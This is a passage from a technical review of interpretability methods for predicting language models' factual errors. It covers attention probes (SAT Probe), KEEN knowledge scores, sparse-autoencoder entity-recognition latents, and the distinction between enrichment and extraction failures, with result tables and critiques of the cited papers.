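Across all 21 combinations of model and relation, including those with the 13-billion-parameter model, SAT Probe scored below confidence in 14, above it in six, and level with it in one. All six higher scores were on mother tongue and citizenship. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the probe as comparable to confidence, which is accurate for the birth-year questions at 7B but not for film directors, where the gap is 0.10. The comparison also slightly favours the probe because, unlike confidence, it needs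 labelled examples of the same kind of question.

The probe may have an advantage on citizenship because it doesn't use the output, and attention to the subject's name doesn't depend directly on how the model then phrases its answer. The score of 0.98 on mother tongue is harder to explain. Correct answers in unexpected wording count as errors, so the probe may partly learn to recognise prompts that the model continues in unexpected ways.

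The probe did not work better on larger models. On basketball players' birth years, the share of correct answers rose from 18% at 7B to 66% at 70B. Confidence became a much better detector, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.81. On films and songs, both detectors were worse at 70B than at 7B.

Even where attention ranks answers fairly well, its top-ranked answers can be wrong more often than those ranked highest by confidence. For film directors at 7B, 15% of the answers in the attention probe's top fifth were wrong, compared with 4% for confidence. For citizenship, the probe did better, with 19% wrong compared with 29% for confidence.

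Popularity alone is a surprisingly good detector of errors. Ranking Llama-2 7B's basketball answers by the player's number of site links gave an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.81 for the probe. With the 70B model, the two methods were nearly equal for football teams (0.76 for popularity, 0.77 for the probe), but the probe was much better for films (0.73 against 0.55). The probe was also hardly better than popularity at identifying which of the 70B model's basketball answers to trust. Among the fifth ranked most likely to be correct, 6% were wrong when ranked by the probe and 7% when ranked by popularity.

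Combining attention with confidence often helped because the two scores fail on different answers. For example, some wrong answers had high confidence but very little attention to the subject. The combined predictor did better than either score alone in nine of the 21 cases, most clearly for headquarters locations at 7B (AUROC 0.84, against 0.77 for confidence and 0.75 for attention). It did worse than the better single score in three cases. The largest drop was for citizenship at 70B, where adding a nearly uninformative confidence score lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.70.

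### Checking each constraint separately

SAT Probe does better relative to confidence on questions with two constraints than on one-fact questions. It had the higher AUROC in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. At 70B, it scored 0.84 against 0.76 for confidence on books, and 0.77 against 0.66 on words. Confidence was clearly better for Nobel laureates at 13B (0.74 against 0.68). Most of these scores are lower than those for one-fact questions, and the models answered most of the two-constraint questions incorrectly.

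The probe can also predict which of the two constraints an answer will fail. Confidence can't do this, because the model assigns one probability to the whole answer. A user could ask the model follow-up questions about each constraint, but that requires running it again. For questions about books, the probe's AUROC on the 7B model was 0.84 for the author and 0.71 for the publication date. Across all models and constraints, AUROC ranged from 0.60, for whether a person named by the 70B model had won a Nobel Prize, to 0.93, for whether a word from the 13B model started with the right letter.

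If these predictions show that a model's answer probably has the right author but may have the wrong date, a checking system could look up only the date. However, each constraint needed its own probe, trained on answers labelled for that constraint, and the researchers specified which tokens expressed the constraint. In ordinary text, some other method would have to find those tokens.

### Stopping a wrong answer early

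A probe that uses only the lower layers could flag an error before the model has finished computing its answer. To test this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained versions of the probe that stopped at different layers. For the 7B and 13B models, using only about the first half of the layers barely changed the probe's average performance on most datasets. Stopping the model at that point would save about half the computing time on answers that the probe predicts are wrong. For the 70B model, the later layers contributed more, so stopping early made the probe slightly worse.

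The total time saved depends on how often the model is wrong. Llama-2 7B got 82% of the birth-year questions wrong, so a perfect detector that stopped each wrong answer halfway through would save about 41% of the total time. Llama-2 70B got only 14% of the film-director questions wrong, which would limit the saving to 7%. A real detector would also stop some answers that would have been correct. Early stopping is therefore most useful when the system can do something else with the question, such as passing it to a larger model, as the researchers suggest.

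### One probe for every relation

A detector that needs separate training for every kind of question would be hard to use widely. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore trained one probe on half the prompts from all seven one-fact datasets and tested it on the other half. Compared with probes trained separately for each dataset, its average AUROC was lower by just over 0.01 for Llama-2 7B, about 0.03 for 13B and about 0.06 for 70B. They describe these differences as "minor performance fluctuations", which is accurate for the 7B model but less so for the larger two.

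| Relation (Llama-2 70B) | Separate probes | Single probe |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year (basketball players) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Founding year (football teams) | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Director (films) | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Performer (songs) | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Citizenship | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Headquarters location | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The score fell for every relation, and the 0.10 drop for songs is not minor. The researchers also describe the single probe as better than popularity, but for football teams with the 70B model, the probe scored 0.71 and popularity 0.76.

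Large datasets crowding out small ones can't be the only reason the scores fell, because the score for basketball players fell too, and they make up about a third of the one-fact prompts. A better explanation comes from the evidence that different relations use different heads. A single set of coefficients has to compromise between a head that matters for birth years and one that matters for song performers. The test was also fairly easy, because the single probe was trained on other examples of every relation. It doesn't show how well the probe would work on a new relation, which a general error detector would have to handle.

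### What the probe responds to

The evidence that weak attention in general predicts errors comes from the grouped birth-year questions, where accuracy increased with the total contribution from the name. The probe's AUROC doesn't show this, because a logistic regression can give some heads negative coefficients, and for those heads, more attention to the subject makes the probe more likely to predict an error.

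The probe works about equally well with attention weights or with the lengths of the attention contributions. On one-fact questions, using contributions gave a slightly higher AUROC in eight of the 21 cases and a lower one in two. On two-constraint questions, weights did better in seven of nine cases. Neither version examines what information the heads move. A head could bring "1985" or "1986" from a player's name with the same weight and the same contribution length, though only one year can be right. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that the content behind these attention patterns remains unclear.

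Attention to the subject also correlates with how well known the subject is. The researchers took 4,022 basketball players with at least 15 site links and trained a linear model on half of them to predict a player's popularity from the attention weights alone. On the other half, the rank correlation between predicted and actual popularity was at least 0.65 for all three Llama-2 models. The probe might therefore be detecting obscure players, about whom the model is usually wrong, rather than failures to recall a particular fact.

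The probe usually predicts errors better than the number of site links does, so popularity, as measured by site links, doesn't fully explain the probe's results. But site links only roughly reflect how often a subject appears in the training data, and attention may measure that frequency more accurately. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask the model several questions about each subject and test whether attention to the subject is weaker on the questions it gets wrong. The four largest datasets contain only one question about each subject, so they can't be used for this test.

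In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a mechanism that supports the first explanation, that attention reflects whether the model recognises the subject. They studied Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's internal vectors into many separate features. They asked the model about several attributes of each player, film, city or song, and called the name known if the model got at least two right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. At the last token of the name, they found one feature that is active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, and another active almost only on unknown ones, such as an invented player called Wilson Brown.

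In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, heads that extract attributes attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues then added the "unknown" feature to the vector of a known name, which reduced the attention the name received from later heads. Adding the "known" feature increased attention. They saw similar effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B, although the "unknown" feature had a weaker effect in the larger Gemma.

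So a recognition signal on the name can control how much attention the name receives, whatever the question. This signal can also be wrong. The chat version of Gemma normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the researchers added the "known" feature to his name. Strong attention to a subject may therefore show only that the model treated the name as familiar. A model can recognise a footballer's name and still have stored no birth year for him, or the wrong one.

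These experiments changed the recognition signal and measured attention, so they don't show that raising attention by itself would correct an error. More attention might help if the subject's vector contains the right attribute and the heads fail to retrieve it, but not if the vector lacks that attribute. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest trying to fix errors by changing the attention to constraints, but they only measured attention.

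### Tests on newer models

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a similar attention probe on two models newer than Llama-2 (2023), LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The probe worked well on errors that depend little on the subject (AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.87) but barely beat chance on errors that depend strongly on it (0.58 for both models). One would expect this result from a probe that detects recognition of the subject.

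Other recent work has found useful attention signals that don't depend on locating the subject. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) also used an L1-regularised probe, on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The probe's input is how far each head's attention departs from an even spread over the tokens, regardless of which tokens receive most of it. This predicted correctness even when measured only over the prompt, but less well than when measured over the answer. In Llama, 54% of the heads the probe selected were in the middle layers, while in Qwen they were spread more evenly across layers. Removing any one of the selected heads made little difference.

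The attention that helps detect errors may also be on tokens far from the subject. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compared right and wrong answers and found a substantial difference only in attention to the two tokens just before the one being written. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) built a classifier using tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention. They found that it relied most on those with a lot of content to pass to other tokens.

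*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) gives a reason why a probe limited to the subject would miss some errors. It reports that the internal signals separating true answers from false ones arise in two ways. Some depend on information flowing from the key words of the question to the answer, and others come mostly from the answer the model has already written. For a substantial share of answers, the flow from the question contributed very little to detecting errors. SAT Probe takes its measurements before the model writes any of the answer, so it can't use the second kind of signal.

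Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggested that instructions could also be treated as constraints. In *When Thinking Fails* (2025), GPT-4o identified the words that expressed each constraint in an instruction, so nobody had to mark them by hand. The study compared models' direct answers with those they gave after writing out their reasoning. When reasoning made a model worse at following an instruction, its attention to the constraint was generally lower while it wrote the answer. This matches the pattern in factual recall, but the researchers describe it as a general trend they saw in hundreds of samples, not as a measurement of how accurately attention predicts failures.

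A model can pay about as much attention, on average, to an instruction when it violates it as when it follows it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured attention when a model was told not to use a particular word. The forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over all heads, so they could hide differences in individual heads that a trained probe would detect.

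In some prompts, stronger attention even goes with wrong answers. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on prompts such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X is false. All ten models attended more to the false claim, on average, when they answered incorrectly. The difference was statistically significant in nine of them and remained so after controlling for the length of the claim. One possible reason is that a model that concentrates on the claim answers whether it is true instead of whether the speaker believes it. The task differs from recalling a fact about a named subject, so these results don't contradict the Llama-2 results. But a detector that treats strong attention as a sign of a correct answer would tend to rate the wrong answers on this task as more reliable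 than the correct ones.

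## Can an error be predicted from the subject's representation alone?

If attention to a name mostly reflects whether the model recognises it, a detector could skip attention and examine the model's representation of the name. When a model has stored little about a subject, its representation at the subject's last token should contain little information about it. A probe could detect this before the model starts its answer, or even before anyone asks a question.

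### A knowledge score for each subject

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built such a probe, called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities). They give the model a text with no question in it, such as "This document describes George Washington", and record the vectors at the last token of the name. The opening words keep the name out of the prompt's unusual first position. KEEN uses three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the network, which in Llama-2 7B are layers 23 to 25 of 32. Gottesman and Geva rescale each entry of these vectors to run from 0 to 1 across subjects, then average the three vectors into one, $z$. The score is

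$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where $\theta$ is a list of learned weights and $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1.

The probe is trained to make this number match the share of questions about the subject that the model answers correctly. The questions came from Wikidata and covered 42 relations, such as birthplace, director and record label. There were 3,472 subjects, with an average of 5.3 questions each. The test used 694 subjects that were not used in training.

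A second version of KEEN first applies the logit lens to the vectors, so its inputs are scores for words instead of the vectors' raw values. Each learned weight then corresponds to a word whose score raises or lowers the predicted accuracy. A smaller variant keeps only the 50 most influential words. The table gives the correlation between each predictor and the model's actual accuracy on each subject, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

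| Predictor | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 6B | Pythia 12B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Last MLP update | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Last attention update | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| KEEN, 50 words | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| KEEN, all words | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
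| KEEN, raw vectors | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The probes in the MLP and attention rows use only what the final layer adds at the last token of the name. They do worse than KEEN, which uses the whole running vector, including every earlier layer's updates. KEEN did about as well with the last three layers, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the gap.

A correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 accounts for roughly a third to a half of the variation between subjects. Some of the rest is noise in the target, because with five questions per subject, a model that could answer half of all possible questions about someone might easily get one or four right. KEEN also scores the least-known subjects too high and the best-known too low.

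The popularity baseline is weaker than it needs to be, because page views are very unevenly distributed and this correlation measures only linear relationships. Gottesman and Geva also tried the logarithm of page views, which raised the baseline from 0.37 to 0.65 for predicting the share of correct claims in biographies written by Vicuna 13B. KEEN, trained to predict the same share, scored 0.66. It stayed ahead in every setting, but the gap in the table overstates how much it adds to a good measure of popularity.

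KEEN detects a signal that carries over between tasks. Scores from a probe trained only on short questions correlated at about 0.6 with the accuracy of the biographies, although the two datasets shared almost no subjects.

KEEN's score may also partly reflect which questions are asked about a subject. The words that raise the score include "Senator" and "Players" in Pythia 12B, and "Movie" in Vicuna 13B. Pythia's accuracy on questions about Rand Paul, whose vector strongly promotes "Senator", was 55%, against an average of 35%. Pythia may recall facts about politicians well, but the Wikidata questions about politicians also differ from those about films, and a politician's country is easier to guess than a film's producer. A probe could use that difference to predict accuracy without measuring how much the model has stored about a particular politician.

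### Finding the signal for an unknown name

KEEN combines thousands of numbers into one score, which makes it hard to tell what it responds to. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to find individual signals. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ has an activation $a_j$, which is zero unless the autoencoder detects that feature in the vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of non-zero activations, so the autoencoder describes each vector with a few features from a very large set. Researchers call these features latents. Many of them respond to something a person can recognise, although training doesn't specify which features to find.

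Ferrando and colleagues used this method to find the "known" and "unknown" features described earlier. They used the names of about 7,500 basketball players, 10,900 films, 7,900 cities and 8,400 songs. They discarded borderline names, those for which the model got exactly one attribute right, which made the known and unknown groups easier to separate.

For each latent $j$, they measured how often it was active at the last token of known and unknown names, and subtracted one share from the other:

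$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

A latent that is active on 70% of unknown films and 10% of known ones would have a separation score of 0.6 for films. The score for known names instead subtracts the unknown rate from the known rate. The latent chosen as a general signal was the one with the highest minimum score across players, films, cities and songs. Latents active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text were excluded.

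In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen "unknown" latent is active on "Michael Joordan" but not on "Michael Jordan", and on "20 Angry Men" but not on "12 Angry Men". The separation scores rise through the early layers and level off around layer 9 of 26. This fits the earlier evidence that enrichment happens mostly in the early layers.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents only respond to surprising text, since familiar names are also easier to predict word by word. In a large sample of web text, they found almost no correlation between the latents' activity and how predictable each token was. They also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" latent was active on 53% of these in Gemma 2 2B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the "known" latent on 6% and 13%. Some of the titles may match older songs, but the "unknown" latent in Gemma was still inactive on almost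 half of the songs, which the model could hardly have known.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured the same two latents on 800 names that had not been used to choose them. The "known" latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.87, and the "unknown" latent with 0.75. These figures measure name recognition, so they can't be compared with the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers.

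Probes that use the whole vector can separate real from invented names better than that. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, trained linear probes at the last token of the name in Pythia models. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the AUROC was over 0.9, and layers just before the middle of the network worked best. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a perfect AUROC from layer 5 onwards. Invented names are an easier test than obscure real ones. Another language model also made up the names that Srinivas and colleagues used, so their probe may partly have learned patterns in the names that model produces.

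### How recognition changes attention

The "unknown" signal is useful for detecting errors mainly because it also affects extraction. An attention weight depends on the vectors at both the attending and attended positions, so changing the name's vector can make later heads attend to it more or less, even when the rest of the prompt stays the same.

Ferrando and colleagues identified two attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 18 and 20, that carry attributes from the name to the position where the model makes its prediction. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the head in layer 18 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and the head in layer 20 promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

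To test whether the latents cause such heads to attend more to known names, they added a latent's direction to the vector at the last token of the name, at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d_j$$

The resulting changes in attention, described earlier, were largest in the heads that extract attributes. Ferrando and colleagues plot the changes for each head but give no overall figure.

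Any large change to a vector could disturb attention, so they also tried adding a random vector of the same length as a control. For a statistical test, they used 100 prompts and compared the chosen latent with ten random latents from the same layer, applied at the same strength. The table shows how many of the ten had a significantly smaller effect in the expected direction than the chosen latent.

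| Model | "Known" latent raises attention | "Unknown" latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The one weak result came from the larger Gemma, where the top "unknown" latent had little more effect than a random one. But that model's second-best "unknown" latent passed nine of the ten tests. The effect therefore isn't limited to one model, though the latent that best identifies unknown names isn't always the one that most affects attention.

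The strength of the push also matters, because forcing a latent to a value it never takes naturally may cause effects that don't occur in ordinary use. The tests on the Gemma models used a strength of 100. This raises the "unknown" latent's score by about 28, according to Che and Li's calibration for Gemma 2 2B. The latent's natural scores on 400 questions about unknown names had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7, so the push would take a typical name to about the top of the natural range. The attention result therefore shows the effect of a very strong "unknown" signal, and an average signal may have much less effect.

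The same latents can make a chat model refuse to answer, but the experiments that showed this steered them at least four times as strongly. When Che and Li set the "unknown" latent to a high but natural value, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

Che and Li also tested whether the "known" latent helps the model answer correctly. They asked the model about the same subject under a common name and a rare one, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole vector at one layer from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the value of the "known" latent lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

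This is good evidence that some errors begin at the subject. The model had stored the fact and could answer the question, but it didn't turn the rare name into a vector that later layers could use. It also shows that the latent marks recognition but doesn't carry the information that produces a right answer. A marker can still help a detector. But Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that sparse autoencoders may do worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows what to detect, and argue that their strength is finding signals nobody had thought of.

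### What the model retrieves for an invented name

Srinivas and colleagues found that Pythia models strongly preferred specific answers, such as a particular town, even when a vaguer answer would have been correct. The models did this for invented people as well as real ones.

In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) examined what the model has retrieved when it gives such an answer. The logit lens, applied to a single prompt, often shows only common words that would fit almost any sentence. Tuomi instead runs two nearly identical prompts and subtracts the second prompt's final-token vector from the first's, which cancels whatever the prompts share. She then applies the unembedding matrix to the difference. The highest-scoring words belong to the first prompt and the lowest-scoring words to the second.

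One pair of prompts was "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" and "Ludvig von Vogelkirche, born in 1859, invented the". The model, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), continued with "Tesla coil" for the real inventor and "first practical electric motor" for the fictional one. At layer 28 of 32, the words on Tesla's side included "alternating" and "electric", while von Vogelkirche's side had "Vog", "v" and "von", pieces of his name. Marie Curie's side had "radio" and "Radiation", while the side for Helena Brandström, a fictional scientist, had "Brand", "M" and "H".

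"Ludvig von Vogelkirche" is seven tokens longer than "Nikola Tesla", and a difference in position can affect the vectors. Tuomi therefore repeated the comparison with an invented name, Halvard Kessler, in three pairs where both names had the same number of tokens. Tesla and Curie gave facts similar to those in the earlier comparison, and Isaac Newton gave "gravity" and "Laws". The invented name gave "Kessler" and unrelated fragments in two pairs. In the pair with Newton, it gave "mineral", "Targ" and "Koen", none of which is part of the name.

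Another example suggests that this reading can catch errors that confidence misses. Phi-2 gave the correct height of Mount Cook in New Zealand, 3,724 metres, and made up a height of about 2,800 metres for a "Mount Silverhorn" in the same range. Its next-word probabilities were about equally spread out in both cases (entropy 2.14 and 2.36), so they were little help in telling which height was real. The contrast gave "volcano" and "climbers" for Mount Cook but only round numbers such as "1100" and "1200" for Mount Silverhorn.

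These are a few examples from one small model. Tuomi chose the paper's cases, which cover several topics, from several hundred readings as the most illustrative. The readings also come from the end of the prompt, after attention has moved information from the name, so they reflect recall as well as enrichment.

KEEN gives broader support for the same pattern, in the vector at the name itself. Many of the words that lower its score are numbers, abbreviations and pieces of words, such as "16", "ac" and "imi" in Pythia 12B. For subjects about which the model answered every question wrong, these tended to rank above the meaningful words that raise the score. The vector for a name the model knows little about seems to be full of such fragments, whether the name is invented or obscure.

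### Why a famous subject can still get a wrong answer

KEEN gives each subject one score rather than scoring individual answers. Pythia 12B answered eight of twelve questions about George Washington correctly, so a perfectly accurate KEEN score for him would be 0.67, and it would be the same for the eight right answers and the four wrong ones. In a biography, the same model wrote that Washington was educated at the College of William and Mary, which is false, although most of its other claims about him were true. Gottesman and Geva acknowledge this limit. KEEN might estimate that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but it can't predict that the model will be wrong about which military academy he attended.

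A score like this can still look like a good error detector if the test covers many subjects. Suppose the model also answers two of twelve questions about an obscure politician correctly, and KEEN's score for him matches that accuracy, at 0.17. The 24 answers together include ten right and fourteen wrong, which makes 140 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 80 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher score in 8, and the two tie in 52. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 106/140, or about 0.76. For the questions about Washington alone, or the politician alone, it is 0.5. A detector tested with only one question per subject, as SAT Probe mostly was, could get much of its AUROC from differences between subjects.

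The subject's vector can also contain the right fact when the answer is wrong. Gottesman and Geva found such cases by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B (training it further) on passages about a single person, after which its answers about other subjects got worse. They selected 85 subjects whose KEEN scores had not fallen along with the model's accuracy. On average, accuracy for these subjects dropped from 50% to 24%, while the score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. For Alexander the Great, accuracy fell from 60% to 36% and the score rose from 0.56 to 0.59.

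They then copied the subject's vectors from a layer between 20 and 23 of the fine-tuned model into layer 30, skipping the layers in between. This raised accuracy by 24 points on average, almost to its earlier level. The test was generous, since a question counted as recovered if copying from any one of the four layers gave the right answer. But much of the lost information was evidently still in the subject's vectors, and the later layers no longer passed it on. A probe that examines only the subject would miss this kind of failure however well it was trained.

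To separate right from wrong answers about the same subject, a detector needs a signal that can depend on the question. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in chat versions of Gemma, at a token between the question and the answer. They left out questions the model refused to answer and searched for latents whose average activation differed most between right and wrong answers. In Gemma 2B, the best latent, at layer 13 of 18, predicted errors about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same latent activates on statements that something is undisclosed or undecided, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

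That AUROC again pools many subjects, so part of it may come from recognising names, and Ferrando and colleagues don't compare it with the model's confidence. A score based on the name alone is better suited to decisions about the whole subject. If KEEN gives a subject a low score, a system could look it up before answering any questions about it, as Gottesman and Geva suggest. A high score is a reason to expect more correct answers about that subject, but not to trust one answer over another.

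## Did the model fail to load the fact, or fail to pick it out?

A model can answer wrongly because it fails to pick out a fact it has loaded, or because it never loaded the fact. When the fine-tuned Llama-2 gave more wrong answers about Alexander the Great, much of the information it failed to use was still in the vector at his name. The vector for an obscure footballer may contain little to retrieve. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tried to sort errors into these two groups.

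In an enrichment failure, the model never loads the right attribute onto the subject's representation. In an extraction failure, it loads the right attribute but selects another. Yu and colleagues call these "knowledge enrichment hallucinations" and "answer extraction hallucinations", and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both. The difference matters for correcting errors, because a system has to look elsewhere for a fact the model never loaded, while rewording the question might be enough if the model did load it.

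### Ranking the right answer

Yu and colleagues took their prompts from ParaRel, a dataset of fill-in-the-blank sentences with several wordings for each relation. They kept only relations with one right answer per subject, which left about 80,000 prompts. The models tested were Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J and the chat version of Llama-2 7B. The researchers took each model's highest-scoring capitalised token as its answer, and counted it as an error unless it matched the beginning of the right answer. They dropped prompts for which none of the model's 50 most likely tokens was capitalised.

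To sort the errors, they applied the logit lens to the MLP update at the last-subject position in every layer. This gives one ranking of the whole vocabulary per layer. They then took the best rank that the right answer $o$ reached in any layer:

$$\rho = \min_{\ell}\,\text{rank}\big(o \text{ in the readout of } m_s^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $m_s^{\ell}$ is the MLP update at the last-subject position $s$ in layer $\ell$. The error is an enrichment failure if $\rho$ is outside the top 1% of the vocabulary, and an extraction failure otherwise. The cut-off is rank 320 for Llama-2, whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and rank 502 for the other two models. For the vast majority of correctly answered prompts, the right answer reached the top 1% in at least one layer.

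In one of the paper's enrichment failures, the model completed "Asprey's headquarters are in" with "New", probably the start of "New York", instead of "London". In one of the paper's extraction failures, it completed "Anti Cimex, developed in" with "France" instead of "Sweden". The paper doesn't give the ranks for these examples, so the ranks in the table below are invented. The table shows only five of the 32 layers.

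| Layer | Rank of "London" at "Asprey" | Rank of "Sweden" at "Anti Cimex" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9,400 | 6,100 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 850 |
| 16 | 1,150 | 45 |
| 22 | 1,800 | 130 |
| 28 | 5,600 | 2,400 |
| Best rank | 1,150 | 45 |
| Type of error | Enrichment failure | Extraction failure |

"London" never reaches the top 320, so it counts as never loaded under the rule. "Sweden" reaches the top 320 in two of these layers, and only one is needed to count as loaded.

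The proportions of the two types varied a lot between models. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives enrichment failures as a share of all prompts, including those the model answered correctly.

| Model | Correct answers | Enrichment failures, share of errors | Extraction failures, share of errors | Enrichment failures, share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% | 11% |
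| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% | 23% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% | 49% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more enrichment failures because it has less general knowledge than newer models. But GPT-J answered slightly more of its prompts correctly than Pythia did, even though this rule counts about twice as many failures to load the answer for GPT-J. The researchers filtered the prompts separately for each model, so the two sets weren't identical. GPT-J's higher failure rate could also be because the logit lens decodes its MLP updates less well.

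### Do the two types differ in other ways?

Any rule with a cut-off produces two groups, so Yu and colleagues looked for differences that the rule hadn't created. They measured how strongly the attention updates at the prediction position favoured the right answer over competing attributes. They defined these attributes as the 100 tokens that the subject's MLP updates promoted most. Attention clearly favoured the right answer when the model was correct, but not in either type of error. A detector that measures this selection step might therefore catch both types without telling them apart. Yu and colleagues argue that a failed enrichment step also disrupts extraction, since later heads can't select an attribute that isn't there.

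They also ran a patching experiment that doesn't depend on the logit lens, based on Meng and colleagues' noise-and-restore test. The experiment measures the model's preference for its wrong answer $o'$ over the right answer $o$:

$$y = \log\frac{p(o')}{p(o)}$$

Here the researchers kept only noise that moved the model towards the right answer. If restoring one MLP or attention update to its original value made the wrong answer more likely again, that update had contributed to the error.

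The largest effects came from MLPs in the lower layers at the subject's tokens for enrichment failures, and from attention in the upper layers at the prediction position for extraction failures. This matches the two proposed causes and is the best evidence that the two groups differ.

The experiment is less informative about why the model didn't give the right answer. Random noise can't add a fact that the model never stored, so when noise lowers $y$ in an enrichment failure, it probably weakens the wrong answer. Restoring an update then shows what supported the wrong answer, but not where recall of the right one failed. The noisy runs may not have been very accurate either. An appendix reports that noise lowered $y$ from 11.7 to 2.3 on average, which (with natural logarithms) leaves the wrong answer about ten times as likely as the right one. The main text describes a stricter selection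 of noise samples, so the appendix figure may come from an earlier version of the experiment.

The two types also differed on simpler measures, averaged here over the three models.

| Measure | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|
| Association between subject and right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association between subject and wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Robustness of the wrong answer to noise | 0.86 | 0.45 |
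| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 4.54 | 4.76 |

Association is the inner product of the starting vectors for the subject and the answer. It is larger when the vectors are longer or point in more similar directions. In extraction failures, the subject had a stronger association with both the right and wrong answers than in enrichment failures. In both kinds of failure, the wrong answer had a stronger association than the right one. Yu and colleagues emphasise this for extraction failures, where they say the model couldn't overcome its initial bias toward the wrong answer, but the ratio was larger in enrichment failures (1.7 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1).

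Robustness is the share of noise samples in which the model still preferred the wrong answer. It was 86% for enrichment failures but only 45% for extraction failures. Yu and colleagues think this is because, in an extraction failure, the model has already retrieved the right answer and is close to selecting it. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the wrong answer depends on a strong association with the name and noise in the name weakens that association.

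Yu and colleagues write that the model is less certain in enrichment failures, but their table shows lower entropy for those errors, which means the model spreads its probability over fewer words and is more certain. The published version has the same mismatch. Their description does match the figures in the paper's first version, *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (2024), which reported entropies of 4.39 for errors that began in early layers and 4.17 for errors that began in late ones. That version made this comparison only for Llama-2 and sorted the errors differently. The difference is small in both versions and changes direction between them, so uncertainty does not reliably distinguish the two types of error.

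The first version sorted errors by patching effects instead of ranks. It called an error "late-site" if restoring components in the upper half of the network revived the wrong answer at least as much as restoring those in the lower half, and "early-site" otherwise. In Llama-2, 31.9% of 6,097 errors were early-site and 68.1% were late-site. These shares are fairly close to the later 22.1% and 77.9%, which suggests that most of Llama-2's errors on such prompts arise late. But the two methods may still group individual errors differently.

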